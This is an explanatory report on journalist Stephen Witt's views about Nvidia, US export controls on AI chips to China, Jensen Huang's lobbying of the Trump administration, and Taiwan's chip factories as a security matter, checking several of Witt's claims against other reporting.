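# Stephen Witt on chip export controls, China and Nvidia's geopolitical position

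## Who Stephen Witt is and how Nvidia's chips reach their buyers

Stephen Witt is an American journalist who wrote *The Thinking Machine* (2025), a biography of Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip company Nvidia in 1993 and is its chief executive. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, also called GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Companies use them to train and run AI models. The United States limits the sale of such chips to China through export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Nvidia has lobbied against the limits and altered its chips to stay within them. In the autumn of 2026, allegations that a Singapore-registered customer had passed Nvidia chips on to China reached Huang personally.

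Witt has commented on each of these matters, often bluntly. The weight his comments deserve depends on what he knows first-hand and who his sources are. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a chip gets from Nvidia's designers to its users.

### Witt's career and sources

Stephen Witt studied mathematics at the University of Chicago, then spent six years working for hedge funds in Chicago and New York, according to his publisher Penguin. He later worked in economic development in East Africa, and graduated from Columbia University's journalism school in 2011. His first book, *How Music Got Free* (2015), was a history of the MP3 file and music piracy. It was a finalist for three prizes, including the Financial Times business book award, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Stephen Witt*. *The Thinking Machine*, published in April 2025, won the Financial Times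 award, by then sponsored by Schroders, and its £30,000 prize that December, according to Shelf Awareness' *Awards* (2025).

ChatGPT turned Witt towards Nvidia. In a podcast interview, Modern CTO's *How Jensen Huang Built the World's Most Valuable Company with Stephen Witt*, he recalled thinking that the chatbot would put him out of work as a writer, and starting to write about AI as a hedge. He got his first interview with Huang by telling The New Yorker that Huang had agreed to a profile and telling Huang that the magazine wanted one, when neither was true. The resulting article, The New Yorker's *THE CHOSEN CHIP* (2023), grew into the book, which Witt wrote in eight or nine months.

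Witt's biography of Huang relies mostly on testimony. Witt held six formal interviews with Huang; he had also wanted to follow him silently through a working day, but Nvidia would not allow it. Huang's favour helped Witt reach friends, colleagues and executives. He spoke to two hundred people around Huang, according to *Jensen Huang biographer Stephen Witt on Nvidia founder’s ‘cult of personality’* (Hoo, 2026), an interview for Singapore's Straits Times. Witt had far more access than most writers on Nvidia, but it was access to people who worked for Huang, admired him or grew rich beside him.

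Witt has come to see this as a weakness. In November 2026, the day after Huang resigned over an affair, Witt told Hoo that Huang's circle hadn't answered certain questions about his private life because, with so much money at stake, "they just had no incentive to tell the truth". (The board reinstated Huang eleven days later, according to The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Return*.) The same people are Witt's sources on the business, so readers can't count on them to have volunteered awkward facts about customers.

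Huang is a difficult source too. In a March 2026 episode of the economics podcast EconTalk, Witt warned that Huang tends to rework the past to suit the story he wants to tell, and that the details of his anecdotes "tend to shift around a bit over time". The host, Russ Roberts, had just repeated Huang's claim that in 1993 the estimated market for Nvidia's first product, a graphics chip for video games, was zero. Witt replied that thirty or forty companies were chasing that market and everyone could see it would be large, and that Huang's "zero-billion-dollar market" was the market for a later product.

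In *The Thinking Machine*, Witt wrote that Huang had no involvement in politics. He later said on EconTalk that Huang "proved me wrong" almost as soon as the book appeared, by befriending Donald Trump. So the book is strongest on how Nvidia grew and how Huang manages it. Much of what Witt has said about selling chips to China comes from later interviews, where he talks fast, rounds his numbers and mixes opinion with reporting.

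Witt's years in finance influence the questions he asks. He told Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘The rocket ship keeps going off’*, a Fortune interview, that he approaches journalism with a shareholder's mindset, and his account of Nvidia is largely about profit margins, competitors and the patience of investors. This perspective helps him explain why the company wants the Chinese market, but it gives him no special authority on whether the controls slow China's army or its AI laboratories.

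### Why AI takes so many chips

Nvidia began by making graphics chips for video games. Drawing a three-dimensional scene requires doing the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, so a graphics chip splits a problem into pieces and works on them simultaneously. An ordinary processor handles far fewer operations at a time. Witt estimated on EconTalk that about 3 per cent of a classic Intel processor is active in each clock cycle, compared with 30 or 40 per cent of an Nvidia chip. Doing more at once makes the Nvidia chip harder to program.

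Neural networks, the software behind today's AI, suit such hardware. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training it consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying big tables of numbers, which divides neatly into parallel pieces. Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto demonstrated this in 2012, when he trained an image-recognition network called AlexNet in his bedroom on two Nvidia gaming cards that cost about $500 each. AlexNet identified pictures far more accurately than earlier programs had, and Witt compares it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He said in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an April 2025 radio interview, that AI would be about ten years behind without Nvidia. That is a guess, but AI does depend on fast parallel hardware.

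AI developers went from using two cards to filling warehouses with them because the same methods kept improving as they added computing power, which surprised many in the field. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that could absorb enormous quantities of text, and Witt credits it with multiplying demand for Nvidia's chips a hundredfold or more. He calls AI a "brute force problem" and the relation between computing and intelligence "basically linear", but this overstates the gains from added computing. In the scaling laws that AI researchers have measured, a model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing used in training, so if a tenfold increase in computing reduces the error by some proportion, reducing it by the same proportion again takes another tenfold increase. This is better for a chip seller than a linear relation, because each further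 improvement requires many more chips.

AI companies need chips to run their models as well as to train them. Chips in data centres compute the answer to each chatbot request, so the need for hardware also grows with the number of users. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106 per cent in a year. It attributed the growth to several leading AI laboratories expanding at the same time, compared with one a year earlier.

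### CUDA and the cost of leaving

Other companies make parallel processors, but Witt says these were slow to displace Nvidia's mainly because of software, particularly CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips.

In the early 2000s, scientists noticed how much arithmetic a gaming card could do and found ways to make the graphics software run their own calculations. Huang decided to build them a proper tool, CUDA, which was free to download. From 2006, The New Yorker profile recounts, he marketed GPUs to the supercomputing community as well as to gamers. Well-funded researchers could get time on supercomputers and had little use for CUDA, so its early users had small budgets and unfashionable ideas. For one medical-imaging project, Nvidia built a machine that cost a couple of million dollars and had two customers. Witt puts Nvidia's total spending on the platform at $10 billion, over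 a decade in which the share price stagnated and investors complained.

Witt calls the commercial plan behind this generosity vendor lock-in. A researcher who learns CUDA writes programs that run only on Nvidia's chips unless they are rewritten. To get faster hardware, the researcher can buy Nvidia's next chip and keep the same code, or buy a rival's and spend months reworking it. This lets Nvidia charge high prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods, was 71.1 per cent in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), down from 75 per cent the year before.

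The same inertia at first worked against Nvidia. Witt told EconTalk that weather forecasters already had a million lines of code and didn't want to rewrite them for a GPU. Neural-network researchers had almost nothing to rewrite, because so few people took their field seriously. Witt often points out that the standard AI textbook of the time gave them about 16 of its 1,100 pages. They built modern AI from scratch on CUDA, so Nvidia's competitors now have to ask AI developers to rewrite their code.

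In the WNYC Studios interview, Witt said that when AI scientists tried a competing chip, it usually either was too slow or required that rewriting. He said on EconTalk that people who have used chips from AMD, Nvidia's nearest American rival in GPUs, find the software in particular inferior. Nvidia also releases new products so often that if a competitor takes a year or two to copy one, the copy is already obsolete. Witt said rivals are "five or 10 years behind".

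He overstated this, and he gave a counter-example himself in the same conversation. Google designs its own AI processor, the TPU, which many developers now use. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and those models compete with the best that run on Nvidia hardware. Switching away from Nvidia mostly takes programmers' time. A company with a few enormous models and hundreds of engineers can do it if the savings on hardware are large enough, but a university group or a small start-up usually can't. Anything that reduces the programming work makes switching easier, and Nvidia's high margins give competitors a strong incentive to win over its customers. Still, *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, put the share of AI tools running on Nvidia hardware at 80 to 90 per cent, which is a dominant position even if the measure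 is loose.

Export controls can weaken the lock-in, because a developer cut off from Nvidia has to switch whether or not it makes commercial sense, and after switching has less reason to come back.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips but owns no chip factories, a model the industry calls "fabless". Witt described the company to Modern CTO as "basically just a giant R&D laboratory". Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips, mostly in Taiwan, and Taiwan's control of this step has made the island a strategic concern well beyond the industry. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia described its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia, with expansion under way in the United States and Latin America.

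A finished chip is of little use until server makers mount it on a board with memory, ordinary processors, networking and cooling. One high-end Nvidia system from 2024 joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single liquid-cooled unit. Many of the companies that buy directly from Nvidia are therefore middlemen. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, part of its accounts, lists distributors and contract manufacturers of servers among its direct customers.

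The last step is the data centre. Its owner may be an AI developer that buys hardware for its own use, or a cloud company that rents computing by the hour to customers who may be on another continent.

The company that Nvidia invoices is often not the one that will use the chips. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. This is not suspicious, since much of the world's server industry is in Taiwan. But it makes sales figures by country a poor guide to where chips end up, and even Nvidia has to estimate where some of its own goods go.

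Export controls affect this chain mainly through licences, each of which permits a particular export. In the United States, the seller applies to the Commerce Department, stating what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. American rules can also apply to goods that never enter the United States, if the manufacturer used American technology or software to make them. Without this provision, the rules would have little effect on a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, a Taiwanese firm builds into a server and a data centre in Malaysia buys.

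The government can intervene most easily at Nvidia's own sale, because there it deals with one large company that keeps records and has a great deal to lose. It can also forbid a chipmaker's factory to produce advanced designs for a named customer, though this affects Chinese chip designers more than Nvidia. Control gets harder after Nvidia's sale. A distributor can name a false end user, or a data centre can resell its servers, and the chips move to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. This is called diversion, and smuggling is its plainest form. Inspectors can visit a site and count machines, but they have to know which site to visit and be allowed in. Chips can also be rented through remote access, which lets a customer in China use chips in a data centre abroad over a network. No chip crosses the Chinese border, so a rule about shipping goods does not by itself cover the arrangement.

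Governments also influence the first step, design, when they define controlled chips by performance, because engineers can design chips to meet the limits. Nvidia built the H20 to stay within earlier American limits so that it could keep selling to China. In early 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, and The Energy Mag reported that the company took a $4.5 billion charge.

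## Nvidia's answer to the controls: altered chips and lobbying

For two and a half years, Nvidia redesigned its chips whenever the US government changed its export limits. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Huang began lobbying to change the limits.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

In autumn 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales to China of Nvidia's two strongest AI chips, the A100 and the newer H100. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2022) that October, set two limits and required a licence only for chips that reached both.

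One limit was 4,800 for processing power, which officials calculate by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. This makes different chips comparable, since a processor can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

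Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 was therefore 4 per cent over the first limit and exactly at the second. The H100 was far over the first and well over the second.

Nvidia had to get under only one of the export limits. It kept the A100's processing power, slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. Chips altered to fall below the limits are known as compliance chips. Chinese buyers lost some speed only when many of these chips worked together.

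Officials closed this gap in October 2023. They dropped the link speed test, according to the National Law Review, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the main control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, wrote in reply to a public comment that it had kept the link test, but the thresholds it adopted contain none. Officials also added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to the legal news service Mondaq, a chip scoring only 1,600 came under the main control if its density reached 5.92. Without a density test, a seller could have split one powerful processor into several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and chips scoring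 at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

The A800 still scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence although nothing about the hardware had changed.

Nvidia's next design, the H20, had reduced arithmetic performance but kept the fast links. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just 32 points below the lower tier's threshold. The chip's area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, also slightly below the limit.

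| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled: reaches both | Controlled: score above 4,800 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Outside: links too slow | Controlled: score above 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Outside: score too low | Outside: just below the lower tier |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Controlled: exceeds both | Controlled: score above 4,800 |

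### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 was better than its score suggests because the 2023 limits took no account of memory. A chatbot produces its answer a fragment at a time, and the chip must read much of the model from memory for each fragment. Memory speed can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed when a chip is running a model, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion because the company reused some materials. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang attacked the restriction on the May earnings call while taking care not to provoke the president who had imposed it.

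The ban on the H20, which the administration had imposed on security grounds, lasted three months. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* that the administration assured Nvidia that summer that it could resume shipments. On December 8, within eight months of the ban, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The H200's processing score is nearly seven times the H20's.

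The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Nvidia still needs a licence for the H200, but officials now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory runs below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 scores around 36,000 with memory at 8,000, so officials still presume they will refuse a licence.

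The conditions are strict on paper. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. Because the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through America on their way to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the United States introduced a tariff at the same time on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The tariff gives the government a way to collect its share.

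Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, justified the change in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Six months later, Nvidia had shipped few of the chips. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy them, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun and were "minimal", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

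The department was lenient in other ways too. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that it had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. In June, Reuters had reported that officials were holding back the listing of the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and more than a hundred others to avoid angering Beijing. The department's one apparent move to tighten controls was its May 31 guidance on a loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, attacked the guidance for letting the subsidiaries keep the chips they already had. Kessler promised further action on chips, and a rule on data centres abroad followed in November (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place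 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Huang in Washington

*The Thinking Machine* is little help here. It was published in the same month as the H20 restriction, too early to cover the lobbying that followed. Its portrayal of Huang as unpolitical was also soon out of date, as Witt has admitted.

Witt gave his fullest account of the campaign on EconTalk. He said that Huang treated Trump as an engineering problem, studying which inputs produced which outputs and then adjusting the inputs until he got what he wanted. He credited Huang with winning permission to sell chips to China, no tariffs on Taiwanese products, and visas for Nvidia's foreign engineers. Witt pointed out that one would have expected Trump to oppose all three. He judged Huang the most successful of the Silicon Valley executives courting the president.

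A few months earlier, Witt had told Lichtenberg that Huang had become "almost like Trump's Thomas Cromwell", referring to Henry VIII's minister. Lichtenberg objected that Huang held no office and that a cabinet secretary would be a closer match. Witt explained the friendship by saying that Trump likes winners and Huang was the biggest one available. He thought the visas might matter to Nvidia even more than China did, because a third or more of its employees are South Asian.

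In April 2026 Witt told the journalist David Pogue that Huang had persuaded Trump to lift the China ban against the wishes of the national security establishment. Witt added that Huang had publicly praised Trump and that Nvidia was helping to pay for the new White House ballroom. Pogue published the interview in *Jensen Huang is a Family Man* (2026), after Huang's resignation.

Other reporting supports the outline of this account. OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* describes Huang travelling with the president, testifying to Congress and charming Washington reporters in the months after the H20 ban. Five days before the H200 announcement, he met Trump to discuss export controls (Reuters, *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*) and also saw Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia was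 then fighting a bill that would have made it offer chips to American customers before getting licences to sell them to countries such as China. By the following June, Huang was saying that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*).

But Witt's phrase on EconTalk, "everything he needs", overstates what Huang gained, though Huang may well have prevented worse. Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200 and weaker chips, under licence, but not to Blackwell. Witt told Pogue that the lifted ban was on "semiconductor equipment", which in the trade means the machines that make chips, but the January rule did not ease controls on those. Taiwan did not escape tariffs either. Its general exports to the United States faced a 20 per cent duty from August 2025, although most chips were exempt, and the January tariff applied to the H200. In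 September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which Nvidia uses.

Witt also attributes the outcome largely to Huang's skill. According to OODA Loop's summary, Huang had allies in the White House who already favoured selling American technology abroad. Trump was negotiating with Beijing over trade at the same time, and Meeks accused him of using export controls as a bargaining chip in those talks. If Meeks is right, Trump had his own reasons to relax the rules, and Huang had less persuading to do. Witt cites nobody who heard Trump and Huang discuss the controls. His account of inputs and outputs is an interpretation of public events by a writer who knows Huang well.

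Witt's reading of Huang's motives has changed too, though his account of the lobbying has not. In April 2026 he told Pogue that Huang seemed to like Trump personally and made no attempt to hide his real self from the media. In November, after the scandal, Hoo reported Witt's theory that Huang adopted personas, and had played Trump's loyal minister when he needed to get chips into China.

Witt explains what Huang wanted, who opposed it and why Trump agreed, but he does not recommend an export policy or say whether the United States should be selling the chips. By contrast, the conservative magazine The American Mind told Huang in *We Need Innovators, Not Influencers* to stop trying to run American foreign policy.

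### Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Huang argues that a ban creates the competitor it is meant to hold back. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which will use the revenue to improve their chips. If they can buy from Nvidia, they will keep writing software for CUDA, which locks them in, and Chinese AI will depend on technology that America controls. About 1.5 million Chinese developers reportedly use Nvidia's tools, and the recent scandal alarmed many in China who feared losing access to them, according to Hilton's *Jensen Huang*. Huang wanted Washington to promote this dependence worldwide. "We need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world," he told reporters in spring 2025, according to Fortune.

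Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, goes further than Huang in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He denies that AI is a weapon or that its development is a race with a finish line. He compares the chip rules with American attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, which officials also treated as a weapon. Businesses and civil society forced the government to back down, and American companies went on to lead the market. He suspects that the large AI laboratories support the controls because they want protection from foreign competitors.

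The case for controls starts from the view that computing power is the decisive American lead. China has plenty of capable engineers and publishes strong models, but it is short of advanced chips. Since AI models improve with more computing, that shortage holds back the rest of its AI work. Chips sold to a Chinese internet company also can't be reliably kept from the army. When commenters on the 2023 rule praised the benefits of trade, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology made it hard to tell which buyers were purely civilian. Another commenter noted that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips. The Bureau agreed that some do, but said that designing hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons requires supercomputers with advanced chips.

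Both cases depend on whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. If Huawei could supply comparable chips in quantity, a ban would deny China very little and give Huawei the market. If it can't, the ban deprives China of computing power for as long as the shortage lasts, and every H200 that Nvidia ships there offsets part of that loss.

China's chips still lag in performance, but no longer hopelessly. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950, due in 2026, which is to perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. By the American formula it scores 8,000, about half the H200's score and less than a quarter of the B200's. That is more than three times the H20's score, so a similar chip altered to comply with the controls would no longer attract Chinese buyers on computing performance alone. This gives some support to Huang's argument that Nvidia has to offer Chinese customers better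 and better chips to keep them. The drawback of his policy is that those chips would also help Chinese laboratories most.

Quantity is the bigger problem for China. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia ships millions. Huawei's manufacturing partner can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines because they are also under export controls. Chinese output has had more than a year to grow since then, but buyers still act as if chips are scarce. Hilton cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that smuggled American chips may supply as much as a third of the computing power behind Chinese AI. Even a much smaller share would be hard to explain if domestic chips were good and plentiful.

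Beijing's own conduct also supports the case for the controls, though less obviously than the evidence so far. In September 2025 the Chinese authorities told the country's technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. After Trump offered the H200, his adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" it (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Huang's plan to keep China dependent can work only with China's consent, and the government there has seen the danger as clearly as he has. It also began building a chip industry before the American sanctions. The $47 billion chip fund that Mueller cites, launched in May 2024, was the third in a series that began in 2014, eight years before the first limits on the A100.

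That does not refute Huang's argument. State money can build factories, but chipmakers also need demanding customers who will put up with poor software and report its faults. Without the controls, Chinese internet companies would mostly have stayed with Nvidia. The controls forced them to become those customers for Chinese chipmakers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that its restrictions might give Chinese suppliers this opportunity. The controls have probably both slowed Chinese AI and helped Chinese chipmakers, and which effect proves larger depends on how fast Huawei can raise production.

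Lifting the ban would no longer reverse Chinese companies' shift to domestic suppliers, because Beijing now steers them there too. Since both the US and Chinese governments intervened, the few H200s delivered by July 2026 don't measure how many the companies would otherwise have bought.

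## Taiwan's chip factories and the AI race as a security matter

Most of the chips that the United States and China are arguing over come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own. Witt discussed the danger of war there near the end of his March 2026 EconTalk interview (transcript, Hoover Institution, 2026).

Witt starts from the premise that Taiwan makes all of the world's most advanced chips. He said that losing its factories for a few years would be about as damaging as losing the Saudi oil fields for as long. China probably couldn't take the factories in working order, because they would shut down or somebody would blow them up. An attack would therefore crash the world economy, including China's, without getting China any chips. The idea that this prospect deters China is known as the Silicon Shield.

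The outline is reasonable, but Witt supported it with some history that is wrong.

### A shield that nobody planned

Witt said Taiwan's position is "on purpose", and that Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, built the company to create what Chang called the Silicon Shield. The phrase came from a journalist, Addison (2000), who set out the idea in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* thirteen years after TSMC's founding. He was thinking of computers and networking equipment as much as chips, and named TSMC only alongside firms such as Acer and Quanta. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese technology researcher, said in *‘Silicon Shield’*, a podcast from the United States Institute of Peace, that the original shield rested on Taiwan's market share in electronics, not on a technological lead.

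Chang describes TSMC's origins as a business matter. In Brookings' *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), he recalled that Taiwanese officials recruited him in 1985 to run a state research institute, where his main task was to turn a struggling chip project into a company. The project's technology was behind that of its American and Japanese competitors, and Taiwan had no chip designers. But its yield, the share of its chips that worked, was very good. A company that only manufactured other firms' designs could use this strength without needing leading technology or its own designers.

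When TSMC was founded in 1987, it would have been hard to plan for the world to depend on it. Lin Hong-wen, who has reported on the industry since 1993, told ChinaTalk in *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War* that TSMC began three or four generations behind the leaders and slowly overtook them only after Morris Chang returned as chief executive in 2009. Lin thinks Taiwan's policy looks farsighted only in hindsight.

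Some evidence points to a security motive. According to the Daily Maverick (2025), the official who proposed the Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, also wanted it to foster a defence industry. That would have armed Taiwan rather than made other countries depend on it. Witt has interviewed Chang and may have heard more from him in private, but he doesn't quote Chang describing such a motive. When CBS asked Chang about the shield in 2022, he said that "maybe somebody will refrain from attacking", according to Taiwan News.

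### How much the world depends on Taiwan

Witt also said that Taiwan's factories shut down for a while during the pandemic, and that this brought the world economy to a halt and left people unable to buy new cars. In fact TSMC kept running, and its revenue in dollars rose by about 31 per cent in 2020. The car-chip shortage began largely because carmakers cancelled orders when sales collapsed that spring. Chipmakers gave the capacity to producers of laptops and other electronics, so carmakers had to wait when car sales recovered early. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip plant worsened the shortage in 2021. The episode still partly supports Witt's case, because a shortage of cheap, simple chips was enough to stop car assembly lines, and a real closure in Taiwan could do much more harm.

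His claim that Taiwan makes "all" of the most advanced chips is only a slight exaggeration. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most advanced processors at 90 to 92 per cent, though the island makes only about a fifth of all chips worldwide. Samsung and Intel have factories for advanced processors outside Taiwan.

TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, where its first factory began volume production in late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first American-made wafer of Blackwell chips. A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into chips. At the time, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. The plant also relies heavily on Taiwan for research, as the analyst Jay Goldberg pointed out in ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*. Its output is small by TSMC's standards. The company originally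 planned for 20,000 wafers a month in Arizona, while all its factories together can make about 1.4 million, including older types.

Witt told WNYC Studios in April 2025 that TSMC's Arizona site, once finished, would probably be able to do most of Nvidia's manufacturing. The complex will take years to build, and TSMC expects it eventually to hold about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for the newest generations of chips.

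Chipmaking is more concentrated than the comparison with Saudi oil suggests. The historian Chris Miller, in William Blair's *Are Microchips the New Oil?*, compared Saudi Arabia's 10 to 15 per cent of world oil production with Taiwan's 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. But an oil shortage would reach every driver within weeks, because fuel burns only once. Chips last for years, so existing phones and data centres would keep working if Taiwan's factories stopped. The first to suffer would be businesses that need a constant supply of new chips, such as electronics manufacturers and AI developers. Even so, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion, according to Fortune (2023).

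Witt's most valuable reporting on this subject is his finding, which surprised him, that Nvidia had made no contingency plans for losing Taiwan. Deb Shoquist, who ran its logistics, told him it was like being asked what she would do "if California fell into the ocean", and Huang had told her not to think about it. The passage, from *The Thinking Machine*, appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. But American security officials were concerned about the industry, and gave executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm classified briefings on a blockade or invasion, according to a SemiWiki summary of a press investigation.

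### Taking the island and its factories

Witt said that an invasion of Taiwan would make D-Day look small. He thought China would need four or five times as many boats and people and would face a longer crossing, but he gave no source. The Allies landed about 156,000 troops in Normandy on the first day, using nearly 7,000 vessels, so by his estimate China would need at least 620,000 troops and 28,000 vessels. That many troops is conceivable, but that many vessels is not. China also wouldn't need so many, since much of the 1944 fleet consisted of small landing craft. The crossing isn't clearly longer either. Taiwan's west coast is about 130 kilometres from China at the nearest point, according to the Taipei Times (2022), and the Allied fleet sailed roughly 160 kilometres from southern England.

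Witt was right that crossing the Taiwan Strait would be dangerous for an invasion fleet. He predicted that autonomous submarines able to sink transport ships would be patrolling the strait "in very short order". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the region, described a similar plan in 2024, saying he meant to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" of drones if China attacked. But the US Navy's large robot submarine, the Orca, has run years behind schedule, so Witt's timing looks optimistic.

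The day before the interview, Witt had read that a US torpedo had sunk a warship in the war with Iran, the first such American sinking since 1945. He saw no obvious strategic or tactical goal in it and took it as a signal to China that the United States could and would sink Chinese boats. He added that this was "just my opinion".

There are simpler explanations. Destroying an enemy's navy is an ordinary aim in war, particularly against a country that can threaten tankers in the Persian Gulf, and a submarine may have been the best-placed weapon. Sinking one ship can also keep others in port. After a British submarine torpedoed the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, Argentina's main surface ships stayed close to home for the rest of the Falklands War. American planners may also have welcomed the effect on Beijing, but Witt offered no evidence that they intended it. The war could even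 have encouraged China. Reuters reported later that month that Taiwan feared China might exploit America's distraction.

Witt's doubt that China could capture working factories is better supported. Most of them stand near beaches where strategists expect Chinese troops to land. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would leave them "non-operable", according to the Taipei Times (2022), and Chang warned that war would destroy them, according to AsiaNews' *For its own 'well-being', China won’t invade Taiwan, says TSMC founder* (2022). Both men had an interest in convincing a possible attacker of this. But the factories also depend on foreign machines, spare parts and engineering support, which an occupier would struggle to obtain. The United States has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers or sending troops to protect the factories, and a US Army journal has advocated bombing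 them, according to Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026).

China might try to gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which a Chinese military operation around Taiwan cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers backed by Chinese state credit then offer to purchase 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage for the island's ships and aircraft if Taiwan accepts. The factories would survive, and an American president would have to decide whether to fire first. Foreign suppliers could still abandon a Chinese-controlled TSMC, so Beijing might end up with factories that slowly fell behind. Even so, Witt's argument covers invasion much better than this kind of pressure.

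### Whether the shield is wearing thin

The Arizona factories pose a problem for the shield. After a visit to Taiwan in 2025, Witt asked on WNYC Studios what would happen if Nvidia no longer needed the island. Hsu (2022) argued that TSMC can move only so much production abroad before Taiwan loses its protection. Brazil and Brazil (2026) warned in *Star Hostage* that a loss of TSMC's dominance could also affect American support for Taiwan. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that the US and Taiwan split chip production evenly, Taiwan's vice-premier said Taiwan would not agree, according to Asia Times.

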